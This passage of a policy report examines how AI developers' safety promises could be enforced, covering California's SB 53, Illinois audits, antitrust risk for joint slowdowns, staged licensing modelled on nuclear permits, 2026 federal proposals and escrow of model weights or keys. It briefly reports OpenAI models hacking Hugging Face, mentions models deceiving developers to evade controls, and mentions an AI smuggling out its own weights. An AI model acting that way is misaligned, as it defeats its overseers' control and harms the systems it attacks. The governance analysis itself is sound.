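In the earlier example, a developer gained $200 million by breaking its promise. Even if the state were certain to find out, a $1 million fine would be one two-hundredth of the loss needed to deter it. It isn't clear from the laws exactly how violations are counted, so the state might count several, but it would need about 200. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably matter more than the fine. Compute providers and customers can't sue under these laws, because only the state Attorney General can bring a case over a broken framework.

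The maximum European fine is much larger. At 3% of annual turnover, it would be $1.5 billion for a developer with turnover of $50 billion. A fine of that size would outweigh a $200 million gain if the chance of paying it were above about 13%, and a $600 million gain if the chance were above 40%. The Commission can fine less, however, and it calculates the limit from the previous year's turnover, which may be far below current turnover for a fast-growing developer. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

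### California's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as an attempt to collect evidence. Companies know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design and disclose their own risk management, while government bodies check what they say. The report is a guide to carrying out the law and does not track which companies have obeyed it.

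Singer and colleagues think California's early decisions will shape its approach for years, especially on which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in frameworks and how to sort incident reports. They call the law a critical first step, but say the state still needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

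SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. It protects employees who report violations and forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. But it does not require an audit, and developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, so outsiders may not have enough information to tell whether a company is following its framework.

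Another weakness emerged when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers a mistake. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

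Illinois has tried to fix the problem of verification through audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The audits don't begin until 2028, so a provider deciding whether to rent out chips now can't rely on them.

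California may act sooner. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The state published its next steps on November 18 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Washington are also discussing bills that would require developers to get approval before acting, rather than enforce the developers' own promises.

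### Commitments in the company's structure

A developer can also try to bind its future managers through its legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This lets them give up profit for safety, but they have wide discretion over how much.

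Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce that balance. They generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A compute provider can sue only if it is also a large shareholder, as Microsoft is in OpenAI, and then it has the mixed motives described earlier. Shareholders can also vote to give up the company's public benefit status.

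Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives some power to people with no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares and gradually gains the right to elect a majority of the board. A board chosen this way might keep the test clause even if investors wanted it dropped. But the trust doesn't enforce particular promises. Anthropic itself and certain long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change them without the trustees' consent.

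State attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's structure because its nonprofit parent holds assets for charitable purposes, which they supervise. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained undertakings from it, including one that directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. The reorganisation also ended an earlier structural commitment, a cap on investors' returns that would have sent any excess to the nonprofit. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who can sue, said in September 2026 that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*), though this is not evidence of a breach.

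The Windfall Clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, is a contract in which a developer would agree in advance to give away a share of any profits that amounted to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Such profits are unlikely for any one company, so the promise costs little when the company signs it. Whoever held enforceable rights under the agreement could sue, so it matters who is given those rights. But the clause covers only the distribution of money, so a developer could honour it fully after releasing a dangerous model. No leading developer appears to have signed one.

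### When rivals promise together

A developer that fears losing the race would rather make a promise together with its rivals, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they offer. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions.

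The plaintiffs rely mainly on public evidence. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed his proposals the same day. The complaint also cites the July statement in which employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

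The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything. If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that a group of competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

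Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases receive three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers each lost $5 worth of service, the companies would owe $150 million. A developer could therefore risk far more by making a safety promise jointly with other companies than California law would make it risk by breaking its own.

Amodei had foreseen the problem. His essay suggested that the government mediate "or at least enable" discussions among the companies, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. In November, for *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies what the government intends to challenge, but it would not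 stop subscribers from suing. An exemption passed by Congress could stop them, but companies might also use it to protect themselves from competition. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, argues that "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies should not control AI safety.

If rivals jointly adopted the example promise, the waiting clause would probably be the riskiest part legally, because its purpose is to delay their next products. An agreement to use outside evaluators would be easier to defend, since each company could still develop and sell its models as fast as it could get them tested.

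## What would a licence granted in stages require?

A government can order every developer to wait, which competitors can't safely agree to do among themselves. One way to impose that wait is a staged licence, under which a developer needs permission for each step in a model's life. The developer has much more to lose than the fines under the state laws in force, because a regulator can keep a finished model off the market by refusing the next step. The developer also can't loosen the licence's terms by itself.

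### Four points of decision

Before training, a developer can disclose the items on Belfield's list, including its security measures and evaluators. A regulator can judge the security and the testing plan, but it has no model to examine. Refusing a licence is cheapest at this point because the developer has not yet paid for the training run.

Before internal deployment, the developer can show test results, its rules on which staff may use the model and its plans for monitoring them. This stage is the regulator's last chance to stop a dangerous model from working on its successor.

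The next stage is limited access for a few chosen customers or security firms. The developer has to show that its safeguards against misuse work and that it can cut off a customer's access. Before general release, it can add what it learned from those customers to its evidence. If the developer then publishes the weights, a regulator can't correct a mistaken approval.

In most of the American proposals, a government agency would decide, sometimes relying on tests by private firms. The law also has to settle what happens if the agency doesn't answer in time. Treating silence as permission puts the risk on the public, while treating it as refusal makes the developer bear the losses from the delay. A developer that had already rented the 20,000 chips of the hypothetical run, at the invented price of $2 per chip per hour, would lose $960,000 for each day they stood idle. At the second step it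 would lose the help of its best model, and at the last two it would lose sales.

Suppose an agency has two evaluation teams, and each needs 30 days per model, so together they finish 24 a year. Five developers submit six models each, for a total of 30. If developers may proceed when the agency hasn't responded, six models go ahead without a finished evaluation. If they must wait for approval, the teams start the next year with a three-month backlog.

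### A reactor's licence comes before the reactor

American nuclear regulators have long licensed power stations that don't exist yet. Under their older procedure, a company needed a permit to build a station and then a separate licence to operate it, so it could spend billions before it knew whether it would be allowed to run the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost roughly $6 billion. Disputes over evacuation plans held up its full operating licence until 1989, and it closed without operating commercially.

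That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted an alternative process, 10 CFR Part 52. Under it, the NRC reviews the site and the design first, then issues a combined licence to build and operate. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, with acceptance criteria that the finished plant must meet before the company loads fuel. Each entry starts with a design commitment, for example that certain pipes will hold their pressure. In that case, the test is to fill the pipes with water at high pressure, and the criterion is a report showing that the results meet the engineering code.

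The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued combined licences for two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, in February 2012. The company could not operate the first reactor until the NRC found that it had met nearly 400 sets of criteria, so the reactor would have stayed idle if the NRC had not acted. To change a criterion during construction, the company needed a licence amendment, and the public could request a hearing on it. The company had to announce its fuel-loading date at least 270 days ahead, and the NRC had to publish a notice at least 180 days ahead. People whom the plant might affect then had 60 days to request a hearing on whether it met the criteria. The NRC found in August 2022 that the first reactor had met them all, and the company loaded fuel that October.

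An applicant's own commitment thus becomes a term of the licence, with a test and a pass mark set before construction starts. A provider or regulator would want nearly the same thing from a pre-training commitment.

The comparison with reactors fails mainly because engineers can predict from a reactor's design how it will behave. The NRC uses the criteria to check that the company built the reactor it approved. An AI developer can build exactly the model it planned and still not know what the model can do, so a regulator that approves the plan knows much less about what it is approving. Criteria written before training can specify which tests to run and how to protect the weights, but they can't cover an ability that nobody expected.

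Fuel loading is also a single event that inspectors can watch. A partly trained model may already be useful, unlike a partly built reactor, which generates no power. Evaluators have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so the test itself involves some of the risk they are trying to assess. Someone could also copy a model onto a hard drive and carry it away, which is impossible with a reactor.

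The stages of nuclear licensing also last much longer than an AI training run. Vogtle's first reactor took more than ten years to get from licence to fuel loading. The 270-day notice alone is about three times as long as the hypothetical 87-day training run.

### How the proposals of 2026 differ

Amodei argued in June that governments should regulate frontier models somewhat as they regulate aircraft. Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five principles:

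- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies;
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole, with a government power to block risky training.

OpenAI's own blueprint, published in June, relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A third plan, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would give the government the power to set standards and inspect companies.

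| | Amodei | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer assesses the risks; government can block risky training | No approval needed | Developer's framework must meet federal standards; government can halt development in an emergency |
| Before internal deployment | Developer assesses the risks, and waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | No approval needed; outside assessors periodically review internal use | Same standards and inspections as for outside use |
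| Before limited access | No separate step | Developer may share the model with testers before or during CAISI's evaluation | No separate step |
| Before general release | Third party tests the model; government can block or reverse the release | CAISI evaluates the model and recommends changes but can't block it | Government examiners test the model and inspect safety practices; government can halt or recall it in an emergency |
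| If the government is late | No rule in the June essay | Developer may release the model without penalty | Emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government has asked a court to extend it |

None of the three is a full staged licence. Amodei's comes closest, but the developer itself would carry out the assessments at the first two steps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would have to carry out an assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

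OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory once CAISI had the expertise. A developer that disagreed with the findings could still release the model if it published them and explained its response. Khan considers this workable for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because disclosure doesn't stop the release and liability comes after the harm. She is more critical of granting permission automatically when CAISI misses its deadline, since the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead.

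Under ARI's plan, a developer could continue without applying for anything as long as it met the standards. Regulators would update those standards regularly, but no update could reduce the public's margin of safety. They could replace an outdated test, which answers the complaint that fixed rules become obsolete, but they couldn't remove it without a replacement. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would stop until they resolved the disagreement.

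ARI's emergency orders would cover dangers that the standards had missed. An order would take effect at once and stay in force during an expedited hearing if the government went to court within 72 hours, but it would lapse after a fixed period without a ruling. To keep an order in force, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The plan covers only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, which the regulator would review regularly.

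Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). A ban avoids the problem of a regulator that can't say no. But someone would still have to decide whether a planned model will have a precursor trait, which is as hard to know before training as any other fact about its abilities. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress.

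AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a more gradual alternative, in which developers would have to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. The government would adjust the share as models became more capable, and auditors would check that developers met it. The scheme requires no yes-or-no decision about any particular model, so nobody would have the right to refuse one.

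The plans also differ on what would happen to existing law. OpenAI would have Congress override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that doing this before CAISI has working methods would remove the state rules with nothing to replace them. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He adds, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. ARI agrees on liability. A developer whose licence protected it from lawsuits would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

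### Releases the government held back

The US government began intervening in releases before Congress had passed any of this. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for review. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the original version allowed the government 90 days and the final version allowed 30.

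The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the order puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they offer a model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The section setting up this arrangement states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The government keeps its powers under other laws, however, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

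On June 12 the department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

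Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought it revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had worked with the government and others to test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

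The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The department had reviewed the security concerns first, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

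In late June the administration asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which officials reportedly considered about as capable as Anthropic's restricted models. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI complied and began with a small group of partners. *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that the company objected to making this the normal procedure and hoped for a wide release within weeks. By November OpenAI had a stronger public model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

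| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control directive | None cited; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Stated criteria | National security, without details | National security; no published test for approving customers |
| Timing | After launch, June 12 to June 30 | Before general release, from late June |
| Who kept access | Nobody outside Anthropic | A small group of partners that the government approved |

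The executive order had called for a voluntary review framework within 60 days. The White House finished it in August and briefed companies but decided not to publish the text. Forlini (2026) reports that only companies that might take part would know the details. The threshold for covered models is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Some of the contents have come out. People briefed on the framework described it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as covering closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, there would be limits on employees' access to the model, secure storage and detailed logs. (It isn't clear from that account whether "employees" means the developer's staff or the government's reviewers.)

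CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the framework's text was still secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. ARI goes further and states that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria, but ARI lists no cases.

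The power the government has used can fairly be called de facto licensing. But developers don't know what standard a model must meet, and outsiders can't tell whether a model has met it. That makes it much less useful than the Vogtle procedure to someone deciding whether to rely on a developer's promise. The June directive did not enforce any promise Anthropic had made, and Anthropic's cooperation before launch did not protect it from losing access to its market.

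### Capture, staff and favouritism

Critics of licensing worry that the companies would end up writing the rules. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with the developers it evaluates. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. Some industry involvement is unavoidable because few experts work anywhere else. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and letting the public body decide the final text. ARI would also restrict moves between examining companies and working for them. These rules would help, though strict limits on job moves would shrink an already small pool of recruits.

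Staffing is the more immediate difficulty. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the greatest strain on that budget would come from expert staff and secure computing facilities, not the computing for the tests. ARI doubts that the government could keep continuously examining every developer as their number grows, and so would eventually let accredited private verifiers do part of the work. But there are only about five frontier developers now, and Khan thinks government evaluators could probably start sooner than a new private industry. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so a larger workload need not depend entirely on funding from Congress.

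Anyone who fears political favouritism can now point to June 2026, when officials stopped one company's models without publishing their grounds and chose another company's customers. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers he names and add protections against arbitrary decisions. ARI would require evidence and a prompt court ruling. Both proposals improve on an unexplained letter, but they may restrain the government less than they appear to, because American courts tend to defer to the executive on national security.

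Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than new ones. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the frontier. A high threshold spares most small companies, and ARI's spending test would do so fairly reliably, but it doesn't help a company about to cross it. Early access can give an advantage too, and Ropes & Gray warns that the choice of trusted partners could create a tier of companies that get the most capable models before their competitors.

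### Refusing a finished model

As in the flood-plain problem, the pressure to approve is strongest at the end, when a developer has spent billions on a model and its investors, customers and perhaps the government want to use it.

Part 52 reduces this pressure by settling most disputes early, when refusal would waste little money. An AI regulator could likewise settle security, named evaluators and waiting periods before the training run, but not the model's abilities. ARI's rule against lowering standards would help at the later steps, because officials could not relax the standard for one expensive model, although they could still interpret it leniently. The pressure hardly arises under OpenAI's plan, because CAISI has no approval to give.

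A developer can also make refusal easier by stopping voluntarily. Constantin reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. However, Anthropic can lift that pause whenever it is satisfied, whereas a licence would leave the decision to someone else.

### The example promise as licence conditions

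A regulator could make the test clause a condition of internal deployment, so that staff could not use the model until the evaluator had reported. ARI's plan comes closest to this, because its standards and examinations apply to internal use. OpenAI's compulsory evaluation applies only before public release, by which time employees may have used the model for months. Amodei's law would require a risk assessment before internal deployment, but from the company itself rather than an outside evaluator. In every case, someone would still have to check that staff had not started using the model early.

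The weights clause suits a licence better, since a regulator could approve hosted access but withhold permission to publish the weights. None of the three plans makes this a separate step. The White House framework, as Axios describes it, does the reverse. A closed model may go through a 30-day review, but an open model, which nobody can withdraw once its weights are published, falls outside the framework.

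Amodei's proposed speed limit would put almost the same promise as the waiting clause into law. Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei calls this an experiment that may be extended, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the 60 in the example promise. The proposed legal wait would also apply only to a much stronger model, so regulators would have to define "much stronger" before they could say when the wait began.

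## What could be placed in escrow, and what would that secure?

During Anthropic's 14-day wait, the finished model stays on the company's own machines, where staff could start using it on the first day. Escrow would take part of that choice away from the developer, because a third party would hold an asset and hand it over only when stated conditions were met. Software buyers have used escrow since at least the 1980s, though for a different purpose.

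### How software escrow works

A software company usually gives its customers object code, which a computer can run, and keeps the source code, which programmers can read and change. If the company closes, its customers can still run the program but can't repair it. Raymond describes the usual compromise in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*. The supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer only if the supplier fails in some agreed way. Suppliers dislike this, partly because a customer can use the threat of release as leverage in a dispute about support. Small suppliers tend to accept it when they need a large customer. A compute provider would have similar bargaining power over an AI developer when chips are scarce.

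ASIS's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) describes how escrowed source code is released. The customer asks the agent for the code, and the agent tells the supplier. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent hands the code over. If it does, the parties usually need an arbitrator or a court. Some release conditions lead to more disputes than others. VITA's *Source code escrow*, guidance for Virginia state agencies, lists both bankruptcy, which can be checked in public records, and "failure to perform any obligation under the agreement", which is easier to dispute.

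The deposit may also turn out to be useless. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and that 92% needed further input from programmers. Iron Mountain sold a checking service, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but even half those rates would be high. Escode, another escrow company, offers to check a deposit by having the code rebuilt either on the owner's systems or in Escode's own clean environment. The second check is better evidence that the deposit is complete, because the owner's machines may supply a piece the deposit lacks.

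Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, doubted that customers needed escrow at all, because agents rarely release anything, software soon goes out of date, and agents limit their own liability. Rare releases don't prove much, since an effective threat of release seldom has to be carried out. The short life of software is a better objection, and it applies strongly to AI models, which rivals may overtake within months.

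Better evidence comes from a case in which the law required escrow. After more than 4,000 votes were lost, North Carolina made suppliers of voting systems deposit all their relevant software with a state-approved agent. North Carolina General Statutes' *Voting systems* (2005) required the supplier's chief executive to swear that the deposit matched the software in use, and to keep that statement true. Replacing code in a working system without telling the state was a felony.

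Diebold Election Systems admitted that it could not comply. *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors* (Carlson 2005) reports that a judge refused to shield Diebold from criminal liability, yet the state elections board certified the company the same week. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that fought Diebold in court, the company then had to withdraw because it had not deposited its code. The board could not lift the criminal penalties, which may be why Diebold withdrew despite being certified.

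### Weights, keys and records

An AI developer could place a model's weights in escrow, or the keys that decrypt them, or records such as test results. Each would secure something very different for someone relying on the developer's promise.

Companies already sell escrow for AI models. Codekeeper, for example, copies a supplier's models, prompts and other components into a deposit every day, checks every month which of the agreed parts are there, and releases them to the customer if the supplier becomes insolvent, ends support or commits a material breach. This keeps the customer's service running, but it would be a poor way to enforce a safety promise. If a developer skipped a test, the custodian would give the untested model to someone else, and the developer would still have its own working copy.

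Holding a decryption key gives the custodian more control. If the weights exist only in encrypted form, nobody can run the model without the key, so the custodian can stop the developer from running it simply by not releasing the key. The difficult part is ensuring that no unencrypted copy exists.

Escrowed records can't stop a developer from breaking a commitment, but they can settle disputes. A dated copy of the evaluation plan would show what the developer intended before the run, and a dated report would show when the evaluator finished. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes the closest published idea, a government register of models. A government receives the information in a register immediately, while an escrow agent keeps it sealed until a condition is met. North Carolina combined the two approaches by having an agent hold voting-system code and letting election officials and the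 state's party chairs review it.

### Several people, one key

A custodian that holds the only key can lose it, misuse it or give in to pressure. The internet's addressing system avoids this by dividing control. When a computer looks up a web address, it can check that the answer is genuine through a chain of digital signatures that ends at a single key, the root key-signing key. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* requires three of seven officers to be present before anyone can activate the device that holds that key. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to the bodies that run the system.

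They meet about four times a year at what the organisers call a ceremony. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains that the participants follow a script, record any deviation from it and film everything from several angles. Since 2018 the public has been able to watch live. Seven other people hold smartcards with parts of a backup key, and five of them would have to combine their parts after a disaster.

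Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret in 1979. If the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it, the person splitting it can use the line y = 7 + 4x and give the holders the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two holders can work out the line from their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, but one holder can't, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that one point reveals nothing about the secret. To require three holders, the system uses a parabola instead of a line, and for larger numbers it uses polynomials of higher degree.

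The choice of rule involves a trade-off. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing its share to thieves in a given year, and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to act when the others ask. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Holders needed | Chance that thieves can unlock the secret | Chance that a proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 2% | 10% |
| Any 3 of 7 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
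| Any 5 of 7 | about 1 in 15 million | 2.6% |
| All 7 | practically zero | 52% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a rule that requires every holder to take part is fragile. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that parties who share control of an AI system could shut it down so often that it becomes useless. The holders' independence matters just as much, because seven holders who all depend on the same developer for income, or answer to the same government, offer much less protection than the table suggests.

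### What researchers have proposed for AI

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the closest design to key escrow, called model locking. The chips encrypt the weights during training, and a national or multilateral oversight body controls the decryption keys. The developer's researchers can train and test the model on authorised chips, but need the body's approval to deploy it or move it elsewhere. This would guard against theft and early release, but would do little to limit how staff use the model on those chips. The paper recommends pairing it with limits on training.

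*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites two proposals that apply before there is a model to lock. Under both, a large training run would start only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. A provider or regulator whose signature was required could withhold it until the developer put its promise in writing, but signing would give it no control over the model afterwards. Any one party could also block a run for reasons of its own.

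Another approach is to divide the model. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) proposes giving each party a different part of the weights, so that they have to cooperate to use the model. The paper ruled out two ways of computing on encrypted or divided numbers because their overhead was too high for training large networks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found relatively little work on model splitting and called for more trials.

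*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that a company could also use shared control to prove that it complies with a rule. An outsider who shared control would know how and when the company used the model, which a provider can't learn from its own readings.

The most practical recent work protects developers from their customers. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, ties a model's weights to approved hardware. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the standard is meant to let customers run a confidential model on their own machines while allowing only an approved application to use the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence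 rather than evidence from real chips. A regulator would need a system that restricts the developer, but under this standard the developer writes the release policy.

No frontier developer appears to have publicly placed its weights, or the keys to them, with an independent custodian. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly within the company for at least as long as the company exists, but it named no outside custodian. *Proof of retention*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a developer could delete an old model without anyone knowing. It suggests that developers regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold a file matching a registered digital fingerprint. An auditor would have to confirm that the file is the model, because a developer could otherwise register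 a file of zeros.

### Copies that nobody declared

A deposit shows that the custodian has a copy, but not that nobody else does. The organisers of the root key avoid this problem by creating it at a planned ceremony and restricting exports from the device that holds it. But a developer has access to its model's weights throughout weeks of training before it deposits anything. Model locking is meant to prevent copying during that period by encrypting the weights from the start, but it requires chips that can do so reliably. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes guarantees against cloning as important for preventing covert copies, but says that full governance built into chips is not yet available for most hardware.

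Countries face a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States might have to let others track large amounts of computing across the country to show that it had no undisclosed system. A hidden copy of a known model would be harder to find than a secret training run, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

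Each extra copy of the weights is also another target for theft. MIRI (2024) lists earlier leaks, including the weights of Meta's LLaMA-1 and of a model from the French developer Mistral. If a model turns out to be extremely dangerous, even the developer's own copy may be too risky to keep. *Model weight preservation* quotes the mathematician Olle Häggström, who argues that keeping such weights could be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. *Proof of retention* describes its own method as safer than escrow because it creates no new copy.

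### When the agreement gives way

Patell and Guest also consider having a country place money, other assets or AI chips in escrow. They find it hard to decide when the country should get them back, because it could wait for their return and then break its word. The same is true of a developer whose promise lasts longer than the deposit. Their most promising answer is to keep chips abroad, where the owner could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. They describe this as speculative, and they have states in mind, not companies. (Money held against a breach works as a bond, and the next section deals with its size.)

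The custodian may be lenient to keep developers' business. VITA's guidance notes that the supplier typically chooses the escrow agent, and an agent that offends one developer may lose others as clients. A state custodian would avoid that conflict of interest but could misuse what it holds. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which is about the identities behind AI agents in China, compares a state custodian with a key shared among several parties. It finds that the shared key resists abuse better, and advises against escrow where courts can't restrain the state.

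Even a well-drafted agreement can fail when a party goes bankrupt. In 1985 an American appeals court allowed a bankrupt company to abandon a technology licence, which left its customer with only a claim for money. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that lets licensees keep their rights, including a right to collect source code from an escrow agent. But a bankruptcy filing automatically halts attempts to take the company's property, and a clause that takes effect solely because of the bankruptcy may be void. When Raymond wrote in 2007, it was still unclear whether the 1988 law would save such a clause in an escrow agreement. Raymond suggested tying the code's release to another event, such as a breach of the maintenance agreement.

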